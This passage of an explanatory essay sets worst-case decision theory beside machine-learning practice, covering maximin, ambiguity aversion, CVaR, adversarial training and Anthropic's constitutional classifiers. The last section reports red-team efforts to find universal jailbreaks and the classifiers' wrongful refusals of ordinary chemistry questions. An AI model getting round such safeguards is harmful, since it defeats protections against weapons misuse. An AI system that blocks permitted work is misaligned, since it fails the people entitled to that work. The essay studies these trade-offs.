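No single probability of heads fits this behaviour. Refusing the bet on heads makes sense only if that probability is below about 0.455, and refusing the bet on tails only if it is above about 0.545. Someone who settles on 0.5 values each bet at 5 cents and takes whichever is on offer. Soares told his friend, Sir Percy, that he would end up richer. Sir Percy answered that he himself does better in the worst case, and loses out only if the first bet disappears before the second arrives.

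Opportunities often do disappear, as Soares points out. A person who refuses both bets in turn gives up a sure 10 cents. Sir Percy could avoid this by planning ahead. If he takes the first bet, and the second follows with a known probability q, his worst expected result is 10q − 6(1 − q) cents, which is positive when q is above 0.375. The rule thus gives different advice when a person applies it to single choices than when they apply it to a whole plan.

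Soares thinks that much apparent aversion to ambiguity has other explanations. In an example he takes from the philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin, one tennis player is much better than the other, but the bettor doesn't know which. Many people would rather bet at even odds on a match between equals. But a bookmaker who offers even odds on one of the unequal players may well know that this player is the weaker one. Refusing is then sensible for a Bayesian too, because the offer is evidence about which player is weaker. Soares allows that a rational agent could dislike ambiguity for its own sake, though he regards the human dislike as a bias.

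### Axioms for a cautious chooser

By then, economists had worked out exactly which postulate Sir Percy gives up. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler started from the usual Bayesian postulates and changed independence. Under the usual version of independence, a person who prefers f to g still prefers f when both are mixed in the same way with a third option h.

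The coin bets show why one might reject independence. Sir Percy values the bet on heads and the bet on tails at minus 6 cents each, so he is indifferent between them. Mixing the heads bet half and half with the tails bet yields a sure 5 cents, while mixing the tails bet with itself leaves it unchanged. Independence requires him to be indifferent between the two mixtures, but he prefers the sure 5 cents. The heads and tails bets hedge each other, and Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the usual independence postulate ignores hedging.

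They put two axioms in its place. Certainty-independence keeps the old requirement only where h is a sure thing, which cannot hedge anything. Uncertainty aversion holds that if a person is indifferent between two options, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. The other axioms are mostly standard: the person can rank all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, an option that is at least as good in every situation ranks at least as high, and the person is not indifferent to everything. Anyone who satisfies all six ranks options as if by a set C of probability distributions and a utility function u:

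$$f \succeq g \iff \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]$$

The left side means that f is at least as good as g. C has the same role as the credal set in Löhr and colleagues' method, so maximin is the case where C contains every distribution.

This gives a good answer to the Chicago case. The absurd result came from letting C include every distribution, and anyone who reads accident statistics can leave out those that give a crash a large chance. If every remaining distribution makes a crash very unlikely, the rule recommends the Chicago job to anyone who wants it enough.

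The theorem is a weaker defence than it may look, though. It shows what follows if a person is averse to uncertainty, but does not show that anyone ought to be. C is also derived from the person's preferences, so it need not match the evidence.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls choosing one option over another objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if its minimum expected utility across the set is at least as high. Taking both coin bets is objectively rational because together they yield 10 cents under every distribution. A single bet on heads is worth minus 6 cents at one end of the range and plus 16 at the other, so the objective standard doesn't settle whether to take it. Sir Percy refuses it only because he decides by the minimum.

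### When little is lost

Rawls himself called maximin an unusual rule, suited to special circumstances. He named three:

1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The alternatives have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The Chicago job fails the first two. A traveller can look up the odds, and cares a great deal about the better job.

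The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), used these conditions to make sense of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against grave harms before the evidence is complete. In one of his examples, the first option brings either 100 dollars or a bullet, and the second brings either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would choose the second and give up the chance of an extra 50 dollars. Gardiner added that the threat must be credible, since otherwise anyone could block any action by imagining a disaster. He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops could meet the conditions. A reply, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), denies that one principle captures what people mean by precaution and points to a variety of practices in navigation.

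Critics say that the conditions make the rule trivial, because people should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. That is true in the extreme case, but few real disputes are like it. Rapid emissions cuts raise energy prices, and banning a crop may take cheap food from poor people. The second condition then fails, and a defender has to argue that maximin is reasonable even when following it means giving up a lot.

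Economists also objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Arrow called concern with the worst outcome "an extreme form of risk aversion". Suppose that each further unit of loss matters k times as much as the one before. Expected utility then favours model B once k is above about 10.5 if rare cases make up 1 per cent of the total, or above about 32 if they make up 0.1 per cent. Maximin picks B however rare the cases are, which expected utility does not do for any finite k.

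However, the calculation uses known probabilities, which Rawls's first condition rules out. A person who picks B without knowing how common the rare cases are may simply dislike relying on a guess. Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) treats the two attitudes as separate grounds for worst-case reasoning.

This reply works only if real ambiguity is common enough to matter, but complete ignorance is probably rare. People can often give at least a range of probabilities, and even someone who assumes the worst odds in that range should choose A unless the range for the rare cases goes above 90 per cent.

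Catastrophe from advanced AI is a more plausible case of deep ambiguity. No record of similar events shows whether the chance of terrible harm in the next fifty years is nearer 10 per cent or 60. That doesn't by itself justify maximin, since giving up the technology to avoid its worst case would also mean giving up large gains in health, safety and income.

Decision-makers who lack probabilities can still ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would have to give up to avoid it. Suppose one policy has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin picks the first. That choice is sensible if the drop from −5 to −6 means that people die, but much less so if it means a minor expense and the gain from 10 to 15 means a cure for a disease. Making this comparison requires knowing roughly how much better or worse each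 outcome is, which is sometimes easier to estimate than a probability. Strong precautions can be reasonable, even if they require considerable sacrifice, when the worst case is extinction and waiting for better evidence is itself dangerous.

How much a society must give up to follow maximin also depends on how many dangers it faces. A society that faces twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability might have enough resources to remove any one of them. But if it follows maximin for each, it may have nothing left to prevent a lesser but still very serious harm that has a 90 per cent chance of happening.

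Some people would rather limit the worst case than optimize it. When the researchers Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked people to choose a principle for distributing goods, most preferred the highest average with a floor below which nobody may fall, over either the highest average alone or the difference principle. The statisticians Hodges and Lehmann had proposed something similar for uncertain choices in 1952. Under their rule, you set the largest loss you can tolerate and, among the options that stay within that limit, pick the one that does best on your best estimate of the odds. This rule picks model A with a limit of 12 and model B with a limit of 11.5.

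## Whether a pessimistic objective expresses a belief or an attitude to risk

A developer accused of hiding a value judgment in a worst-case objective can reasonably reply that the objective may express a belief about the odds, and so add no value judgment to those already in an ordinary average. For example, model A loses 1 in ordinary cases and 12 in rare ones, while model B loses 10 and 11. Someone who only wants a low average loss will choose B if they think the rare cases make up more than 90 per cent of all cases. They may be badly wrong about the odds, but they need no special concern for bad outcomes. Several kinds of pessimistic objective are equivalent to ordinary averages taken under more pessimistic odds, so the reply applies well beyond this example.

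### The odds that fit a minimax choice

Suppose an opponent picks the probability p of the rare case, and the developer then picks the model with the lower average loss at that p. The developer picks A when p is below 0.9 and B when it is above. The developer's average loss rises with p and reaches 11 at p = 1, so an opponent who wants that loss to be as high as possible picks p = 1. Statisticians call this the least favourable prior, a prior being a probability assigned before seeing the evidence. A developer who believed it would choose B, which is also the model that the worst-case rule selects.

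Von Neumann's minimax theorem generalises this agreement. If there are finitely many options and situations, and the chooser can also choose at random, then a minimax choice is among the best choices for someone who believes the least favourable prior.

The condition about picking by lot matters. Suppose we add model C, which loses 100 in ordinary cases and nothing in rare ones. Picking A by lot about 90 per cent of the time and C otherwise gives an average loss of about 10.8 in either kind of case, which beats B's worst loss of 11. The least favourable prior then gives rare cases a probability of 0.89. Under that prior A and C have the same average loss, so minimising average loss allows the mixture but doesn't favour it over A or C alone.

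This also removes a difficulty in Harsanyi's election bet, where a maximin chooser seemed to have to be certain both that candidate X would win and that X would lose. Each bet has its own worst outcome, but the least favourable prior is a single prior for the whole set of options. For these two bets, it gives X an even chance of winning, which makes their expected payoffs equal.

The prior's dependence on the list makes it awkward to call it a belief. Adding model C provides no information about how common rare cases are, yet it moves the prior from 1 to 0.89. With only A and B available, a network fault that adds 20 to every ordinary loss moves it from 1 to 0. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, insist that beliefs should change only in response to facts. They quote the economist Robert Aumann, who noted that we criticize people for letting their preferences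 colour their judgment. A probability that changes with the losses looks like wishful thinking in reverse. But it takes several choices to reveal this, because someone who sincerely held the prior as a belief could also choose B once.

### Heavier odds or heavier losses

CVaR over the worst fraction τ of cases can also be read as either a belief or an attitude to risk. It equals the highest expected loss an adversary can cause by multiplying each case's probability by at most 1/τ. The adversary does the most damage by raising the probability of the worst case to that cap, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. All the probability then lies on the worst τ of cases, each raised by the same factor, so the expected loss is the average over those cases.

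The choice switches to B when τ is about 1.1 per cent, because the rare case's new probability, 0.01/τ, then reaches 0.9. Someone who thought rare cases were ninety times as common as they are in the data would give the rare case the same probability and so be at the same switching point.

Holland and Tanabe give another formula for CVaR, which has no adversary in it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \min_c \Big\{\, c + \tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - c,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

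Here c is an allowance for loss, and each unit of loss above it is weighted by 1/τ. When τ is 5 per cent, the weight is 20 and the best allowance for model A is 1. The rare case has a probability of 0.01, and its loss exceeds the allowance by 11, so the CVaR is 1 + 20 × 0.01 × 11 = 3.2. The adversary's odds gave the same figure, but this calculation uses only the true odds. The weight of 20 now measures how much someone minds a loss above the allowance.

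### A price on implausible odds

A third kind of objective lets the adversary choose any distribution Q, at a price that rises as Q departs from the estimated distribution P. The price uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average under Q of log(Q/P). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. A number t sets how cheap departures are, and the result is

$$\max_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \tfrac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \Big\} = \tfrac{1}{t}\,\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{tL}\big]$$

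To see why, let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each case's probability by exp(tL) and then divides by Z = 𝔼ₚ[exp(tL)], so that the total is 1. Writing out the divergence of any Q from Q* and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \tfrac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \tfrac{1}{t}\log Z - \tfrac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*)$$

The last term is zero when Q is Q* and lowers the total otherwise, so the maximum is (log Z)/t.

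This maximum is also the score that a risk-averse person with exponential utility would give if they fully accepted P. Holland and Tanabe describe it as a certainty equivalent, the sure loss that the person would find exactly as bad as the gamble. For this person, each further unit of loss matters exp(t) times as much as the one before. At t = 1, model A scores about 7.4 and B about 10.0. The scores cross at about t = 2.35, where exp(t) is about 10.5.

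At the point where A and B score equally, the adversary makes the rare case almost certain when attacking A but raises its probability only to about 10 per cent when attacking B, because the rare case is much worse than an ordinary one for A and only slightly worse for B. No single belief produces both scores, but once B is ahead, any belief that gives the rare case a probability above 0.9 leads to the same choice.

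Holland and Tanabe warn that if developers put a fixed limit on the divergence instead of penalizing it, the matching t changes from model to model. Minimizing the worst case within the limit is therefore not in general the same as minimizing the exponential objective at one fixed t.

Economists call preferences with a KL penalty "multiplier preferences". *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* proves that they are exactly the overlap of two larger families. People in the first family rank options by a worst case with some penalty on the distributions considered, while people in the second take an average under one distribution after transforming the utilities. Someone with multiplier preferences could accurately describe themselves either way.

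A reader therefore can't tell from a formula whether its author holds a pessimistic belief or dislikes risk. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* makes a related point about theories of choice in general: two descriptions of a person may imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. A third reading of the exponential objective is that it partly corrects a badly chosen scale, such as one that counts a bruise as a loss of 11 and a death as a loss of 12.

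### What more data should change

One way to tell these motives apart is to ask whether the developer would become less pessimistic after learning the odds. They should if their pessimism rests on ignorance, but they need not if it rests on risk aversion. Aumann's remarks, quoted by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, support this test. He says it makes sense to ask an expert what the probabilities are, but not what one's tastes should be.

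Suppose a developer has no idea how common rare cases are and starts logging conversations. After each batch, the developer calculates a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of rare cases and compares the two models at its upper limit.

| Logged cases | Rare ones found | Highest share left open | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97.5% | 11.7 | 11.0 | B |
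| 2 | 0 | 84.2% | 10.3 | 10.8 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 30.8% | 4.4 | 10.3 | A |
| 100 | 1 | 5.4% | 1.6 | 10.1 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.2% | 1.1 | 10.0 | A |

The second ordinary conversation ends the case for B. (The least favourable prior is even less plausible as a belief, because under it every case is a rare one, so the first ordinary conversation refutes it.) By contrast, a developer who minimizes CVaR over the worst 1 per cent still picks B after 10,000 conversations, and would after ten million if rare cases remained at 1 per cent. A developer who knows all this and keeps B can no longer justify the choice by not knowing how common rare cases are.

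Some worst-case objectives pass this test by design. Holland and Tanabe describe work in which researchers seek a low ordinary average loss by minimizing the worst expected loss over distributions close to the training data. The method avoids models whose losses vary widely, because such models may look better on a small sample than they are. The guarantee includes an allowance for this, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training cases.

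But evidence doesn't always narrow the range of reasonable probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing black is exactly one third. If someone draws a ball and announces only that it isn't yellow, the chance that it is black could be anything from one third, if there are no yellow balls, to 1, if there are no red ones. A person who goes by the worst probability prefers a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow" before the announcement, and reverses that preference afterwards. If they foresee this, they may prefer not to hear the announcement at all. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refuses to look at data should be embarrassed. The test should therefore use evidence about how often things happen, such as repeated draws from the urn, rather than just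 any news.

The test also requires relevant data, which developers lack for future users and for catastrophes from advanced AI. They can still state in advance what they would need to learn before making the objective less pessimistic. If they can't name anything, it becomes hard to believe that they chose a pessimistic objective because of what they don't know.

### Caution when the odds are known

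Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, treats attitudes to risk and to ambiguity as "conceptually independent". One of her examples is a trip to the beach, worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 per cent. You are sure of at least 2, with an 80 per cent chance of 1 more and a 40 per cent chance of a further 3. Weighting each step by its probability gives the expected value, 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. A risk-avoidant person gives less weight to the steps that require good luck. If they square the probabilities, the weights become 0.64 and 0.16 and the trip is worth 3.12, although they know all the odds. An ambiguity-averse person, by contrast, leans towards 3.3 if conflicting forecasts mean the expected value could be anywhere from 3.3 to 4.7.

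Squaring the probabilities hardly affects the choice between A and B. The 99 per cent chance of avoiding the rare case gets a weight of about 98 per cent, so the weight on the rare case rises from 1 to about 2 per cent. Lifting it to 90 per cent would require raising probabilities to about the 229th power. Risk-avoidance can therefore justify giving rare failures some extra weight that is still far less than the worst-case rule gives them.

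Risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion can also lead to different choices. Suppose you have 200 dollars for two equally promising charities. Each 100 dollars does 1 unit of good, or 2 if the charity's method works, and nothing else is at stake. Buchak shows that a risk-avoidant donor splits the money unless the two methods would succeed in exactly the same circumstances, because splitting makes a middling result more likely. An ambiguity-averse donor has no reason to prefer splitting if the two probabilities of success could both be at their lowest together, because splitting then offers no protection. Splitting helps this donor only when a low probability for one charity goes with a high one for the other, as when their methods rest on rival theories of the same disease.

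Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* that risk-avoidance is a better foundation than ambiguity aversion for Rawls's difference principle and the precautionary principle, because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to people who hold those principles. Rawls's case makes this plausible. If the people behind the veil of ignorance learned that exactly 1 per cent of them would be destitute, no ambiguity would remain, but someone who cared about the worst-off would hardly conclude that destitution now mattered less. Her essay *Weighing the risks of climate change* recommends giving more weight to worse consequences but still some weight to better ones. This often leads to advice similar to that of the precautionary principle, but it takes the downsides of precaution into account.

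If Buchak is right, the developer's reply is weaker than it first seemed. The best case for attending to bad outcomes would then be a view about how much they should count. Data can't supply that view, and it needs its own defence. But her argument is about what best supports these principles, not what any particular developer has in mind. A developer who cites thin data as the reason for training on a worst case may be giving their actual reason.

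### Suspending judgment without assuming the worst

Even real ignorance of the probabilities doesn't by itself justify pessimism. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) considers a person who finds a range of probabilities reasonable and suspends judgment among them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule judges each option by the probability in the range that is worst for it. Critics call this paranoid, but Nehring replies that they mistake the worst probability for the person's belief, which remains the whole range. He still objects to the choices the rule leads to, because they rest on one estimate and ignore the others. He wants choices to be robust, meaning that they avoid arbitrariness and give due weight to every reasonable estimate. Engineers often use "robust" to mean nearly the opposite, which is good performance in the worst case.

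His main example is Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. Compared with a secular life, following any one faith gains 19 units if its god exists and loses 1 otherwise, so it is worth choosing only if that god's probability is above 5 per cent. If the evidence is the same for more than twenty faiths, and at most one of the gods exists, they can't all have a probability above 5 per cent. Anyone who picks one anyway is acting on a hope that the evidence doesn't support. The same reasoning applies to fears. A developer who sacrifices ordinary performance to guard against one rare case, and then does the same for a second, may be acting as if each had a probability above 90 per cent, which is impossible if the two can't occur together.

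Nehring has also proposed a rule for robust choice. It scores each option at each extreme of the range of probabilities, from 0 for the worst achievable average loss to 1 for the best, and picks the option whose lowest score is highest. Suppose the share of rare cases could reasonably be anything from 1 to 100 per cent. Model A scores 1 at 1 per cent and 0 at 100 per cent, while B does the reverse. A fair coin toss between them scores 0.5 at both extremes, so the rule recommends it. The coin toss has an expected loss of 11.5 at 100 per cent, against 11 for B, but about 5.6 at 1 per cent, against 10 for B.

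Choosing a safety method by coin toss seems odd, since it ignores how much is at stake on each side. Nehring's answer is that someone who finds the stakes decisive should commit to a narrower range of probabilities, though he suspects that his rule is too simple. Still, the example shows that a developer can be thoroughly unsure of the odds and refuse to act on the worst of them. A developer who moves from "we don't know the odds" to "we should assume the worst" is therefore relying on something besides ignorance, possibly an aversion to ambiguity.

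### Who sets the odds

Some apparent aversion to ambiguity is ordinary suspicion. Soares describes a version of Ellsberg's experiment with a separate urn for each choice, where the person offering the bets also fills the urns. A bettor who expects to be cheated will assume that the first urn's 60 balls of unknown colour are all yellow, which makes red a better bet than black. They will assume that the second urn's are all black, so that "black or yellow" has 60 winning balls out of 90 and "red or yellow" has only 30. Ellsberg found these choices puzzling, but here both maximize expected winnings, given the bettor's sensible beliefs about the urns.

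Al-Najjar and Weinstein think much of the ambiguity aversion seen in laboratories is a habit learned elsewhere. People who bet on horses or buy used cars deal with others who know more than they do or can change the odds, so they learn to avoid bets with unknown odds. They then do the same in experiments where nobody is manipulating anything. On this account, the caution is rational when there is an opponent but a mistake when there isn't. Soares also suggests that ambiguity aversion might usefully offset overconfidence in our own predictions, though he warns against trusting such stories too readily.

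For a developer, it therefore matters whether anyone can change how often the rare case occurs. A rate of 1 per cent in the logs comes from users who weren't looking for it. An attacker who discovers the case can send only that, so someone who expects attackers may choose B on expected loss alone. But this requires a specific belief about how common or how harmful attacks will be. With these losses, attackers would have to send about nine tenths of all requests before B had the lower average, unless a successful attack does more harm than a loss of 12 suggests.

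## Adversarial training: preparing for the worst input

Image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph, can fail in ways that almost never occur by chance but that an attacker can cause at will. Changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice can make a good classifier label a cat as a dog. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on images changed in this way.

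### Search, train, repeat

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In their version, Δ is the set of permitted changes δ, each of which can make any pixel brighter or darker by at most ε. In the tests on colour photographs, ε was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They trace formulas of this type back to Wald.

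The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. The training algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start with a random permitted change to a training image.
2. Work out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and move it a small step that way.
3. Pull any pixel that has passed the limit back to it.
4. Repeat the last two steps several times (seven in all, for the colour photographs).
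5. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image, then search again on other images.

With α and η for the sizes of the steps, and ∇ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the two updates are

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell$$

The search can't try every permitted change, so it finds only an approximate maximum, and the true worst case may be worse. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended with very similar losses, which suggests that they weren't missing much. Shorter searches are riskier. When the team trained a network using a single large step per image, it learned to resist that step but still failed against the longer search.

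On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary training gave 95.2 per cent accuracy. After adversarial training, accuracy was 87.3 per cent on unaltered images and 45.8 per cent under the strongest attack tried. Small networks did much worse. Some that ordinary training had made accurate ended up giving the same answer to every image, which left an attacker unable to change their answers but made them useless as classifiers.

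### An opponent searches and nature does not

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model. It correctly classified 94.38 per cent of unchanged images, and 91.31 per cent after random changes within the usual limit. Accuracy fell to 1.25 per cent when an attacker's algorithm chose the changes within the same limit. Camera noise and bad weather are more like the random changes, because they aren't chosen to exploit the model's weak points.

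The maximum in the formula fits a zero-sum game in which the attacker sees the finished model and gains whatever the defender loses. In that game, the defender can expect the attacker to choose the worst permitted change, so even a defender with no special aversion to risk has reason to prepare for it.

The forecast is less reliable if attackers have to choose their method before they see the model. Their attacks then follow some fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on an ordinary average. The forecast is also less reliable if attackers want something other than the defender's greatest loss. A spammer, for example, gains by getting an advertisement through the filter, but gains nothing when the filter sends a job offer to the spam folder.

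For cases without an opponent, Robey and colleagues propose a rule between the average and the maximum loss. A model must withstand most permitted changes but may fail on a small share ρ of them. In practice, they train on the CVaR of the loss over random changes to each image. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Its middle column shows the share of images that a model gets right under at least 99 per cent of random changes.

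| Training | Unchanged images | Right under 99% of random changes | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Most changes | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

If the only threat is random noise, adversarial training lowers accuracy by ten points and still protects less well than Robey and colleagues' rule. But their rule is useless against an attacker.

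They also prove that, in an idealised problem, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of features in each input grows, as long as ρ is even slightly above zero. The loss remains if ρ is exactly zero. When there are very many features, the whole loss therefore comes from a tiny share of the permitted changes, which random noise would almost never produce but an attacker would look for.

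### What robustness costs

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. They imagined a classifier that has to tell two kinds of object apart. One feature of each object points to the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Many others each say almost nothing, but their average is right more than 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary training relies on the average. An attacker who can shift every weak feature slightly can make that average point the wrong way, while the strong feature is too large to shift. With p for the reliability of the strong feature and e for the error rate on unchanged inputs, they prove that

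$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\, e$$

When p is 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier that errs on 1 per cent of unchanged inputs can therefore be right at most 19 per cent of the time under attack. One that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without an attack. More data doesn't help, because the attacker can always reverse the weak features.

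In their experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unchanged images more as the limit on the size of the permitted changes rose. Accuracy was 92.20 per cent with ordinary training, and adversarial training lowered it to 89.64 per cent with a limit of 2, 86.54 with a limit of 4 and 79.57 with a limit of 8. At the limit of 8, it raised accuracy under attack from zero to 41.93 per cent. Adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on unchanged images when there were few training images, and the features it produced matched human perception better.

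Two replies dispute how general the theorem is. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attacker in the imagined problem doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, so the conclusion depends on how one defines them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" in image classification and points to the limits of current training methods. If that is right, better methods could remove the trade-off, but a developer still has to choose among the methods that exist.

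The figures of Tsipras and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of when adversarial training is the better choice. They trained a third model on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked images, and it classified 84.72 per cent of images correctly when they were unchanged and 37.56 per cent under attack. If every mistake counts the same, the ordinary model makes the fewest mistakes when attackers send less than about 17 per cent of all images, the mixed model when they send between 17 and 54 per cent, and the purely adversarially trained model when they send more. If attackers send 1 per cent of images, a mistake under attack has to be about 30 times as bad as an ordinary one before the adversarially trained model is a better choice than the ordinary one. Developers may be able to measure the share of attacked images from logs, but somebody has to judge whether it is reasonable to treat a mistake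 under attack as 30 times as bad.

An average can also hide which groups lose accuracy. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes research in which adversarial training caused large gaps in accuracy and robustness between groups of data.

### Whether the assumed attacker exists

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for real systems whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody can see. They found no convincing case. A favourite example in the field was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could cover the sign or knock it over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind can also blow them over.

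An attacker can also keep submitting unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on these images makes this easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that people should assume such a defence makes a system less secure unless they have a specific argument to the contrary.

One of the co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, took a different view in a separate passage. He thought it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are, so developers should estimate how often they will be. In his example, one defence beats having none only if attackers are present at least 7.1 per cent of the time, and another is never the best choice, however often attackers are present.

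Choosing Δ is also a judgment. Tsipras and colleagues call the right set of changes "domain specific", but researchers mostly used a limit on how much each pixel could change because it is easy to compute. That limit is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most pictures it counts as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained, and that nobody had broken within its pixel limit. When they altered only the background, with no limit on how much, and left the digits readable, the classifier got every image wrong.

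Choosing the loss function also requires a judgment about which mistakes matter. The usual measure of robustness counts every wrong label equally, but Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting a piece of spam through. A developer who changed those weights would train a different model against the same attacker.

### Screening requests to a language model

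Chatbots face real attackers, users who write prompts called jailbreaks to get answers that the developer trained the model to refuse. Developers look for such prompts, by hand or with other models, and then train the model to refuse them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Constitutional Classifiers* that this is common practice for leading models but leaves them open to universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly every question in a field. In their early experiments, what a model learned from successful attacks in ordinary text did not reliably carry over to computer code. Prompts have no equivalent of ε, so developers can search only a small part of the uncertainty set.

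Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore used separate classifiers to screen conversations with its model Claude. One checks the user's request and another checks the reply as Claude writes it, and either can stop the exchange. They trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

An estimated 3,000 hours or more went into testing a prototype, as 183 active testers tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to 15,000 dollars for a method that worked on all ten. None of the 113 reports contained one, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic.

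The team then built a version for chemical weapons that refused much less often. On artificially generated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, participants in a public contest to break the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

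*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A detector that uses very little computing monitors Claude's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent, to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, some perhaps rightly. It needed 3.5 per cent of the extra computing that the older design required. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on eight questions, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

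The gains are real but smaller than the headline comparison suggests. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073 per cent of traffic, not 0.38 per cent. Two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one, at 0.036 and 0.038 per cent, but needed far more computing, so part of the final design's saving in computing meant more refusals for users. The team also reports 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts for the final design, against 0.019 for the older one. The lower figure comes from a single discovery in 198,000 attempts, which, if discoveries are independent, is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand.

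Neither team followed the worst-case rule strictly. A system that refuses every request has the best possible worst case, and the prototype refused nearly half. For the later version, Sharma and colleagues set limits on wrongful refusals, such as an increase of at most half a percentage point on one collection of longer conversations, and then chose the settings that caught the most attacks within those limits. This reverses Hodges and Lehmann's rule, because it limits the harm to ordinary use instead of the worst loss. The value judgment is mostly in the choice of limits, which they published.

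The successor also relies less on a maximum score inside the classifier. By the end of its training, the 2025 reply classifier judged each reply by the highest score it had reached so far, so one odd word could get a harmless answer flagged. Cunningham and colleagues trained the new detector on scores averaged over 16 neighbouring words or word fragments. This change alone let fewer attacks through at the same refusal rate.

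### Who gets refused

Chemists and chemistry students face far more refusals than other users. In 3.4 per cent of ordinary chemistry-related conversations, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers blocked a response that Claude would have given, about nine times the increase in refusals across general traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of questions from a general chemistry test and 26 per cent from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their low-compute detector flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. An overall rate of 0.05 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often a working chemist will be refused.

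This reverses the trade-off between minority-language users and everyone else under model B. Here, a small group bears the burden of protecting everyone, including people who never use the chatbot.

### When one success is enough

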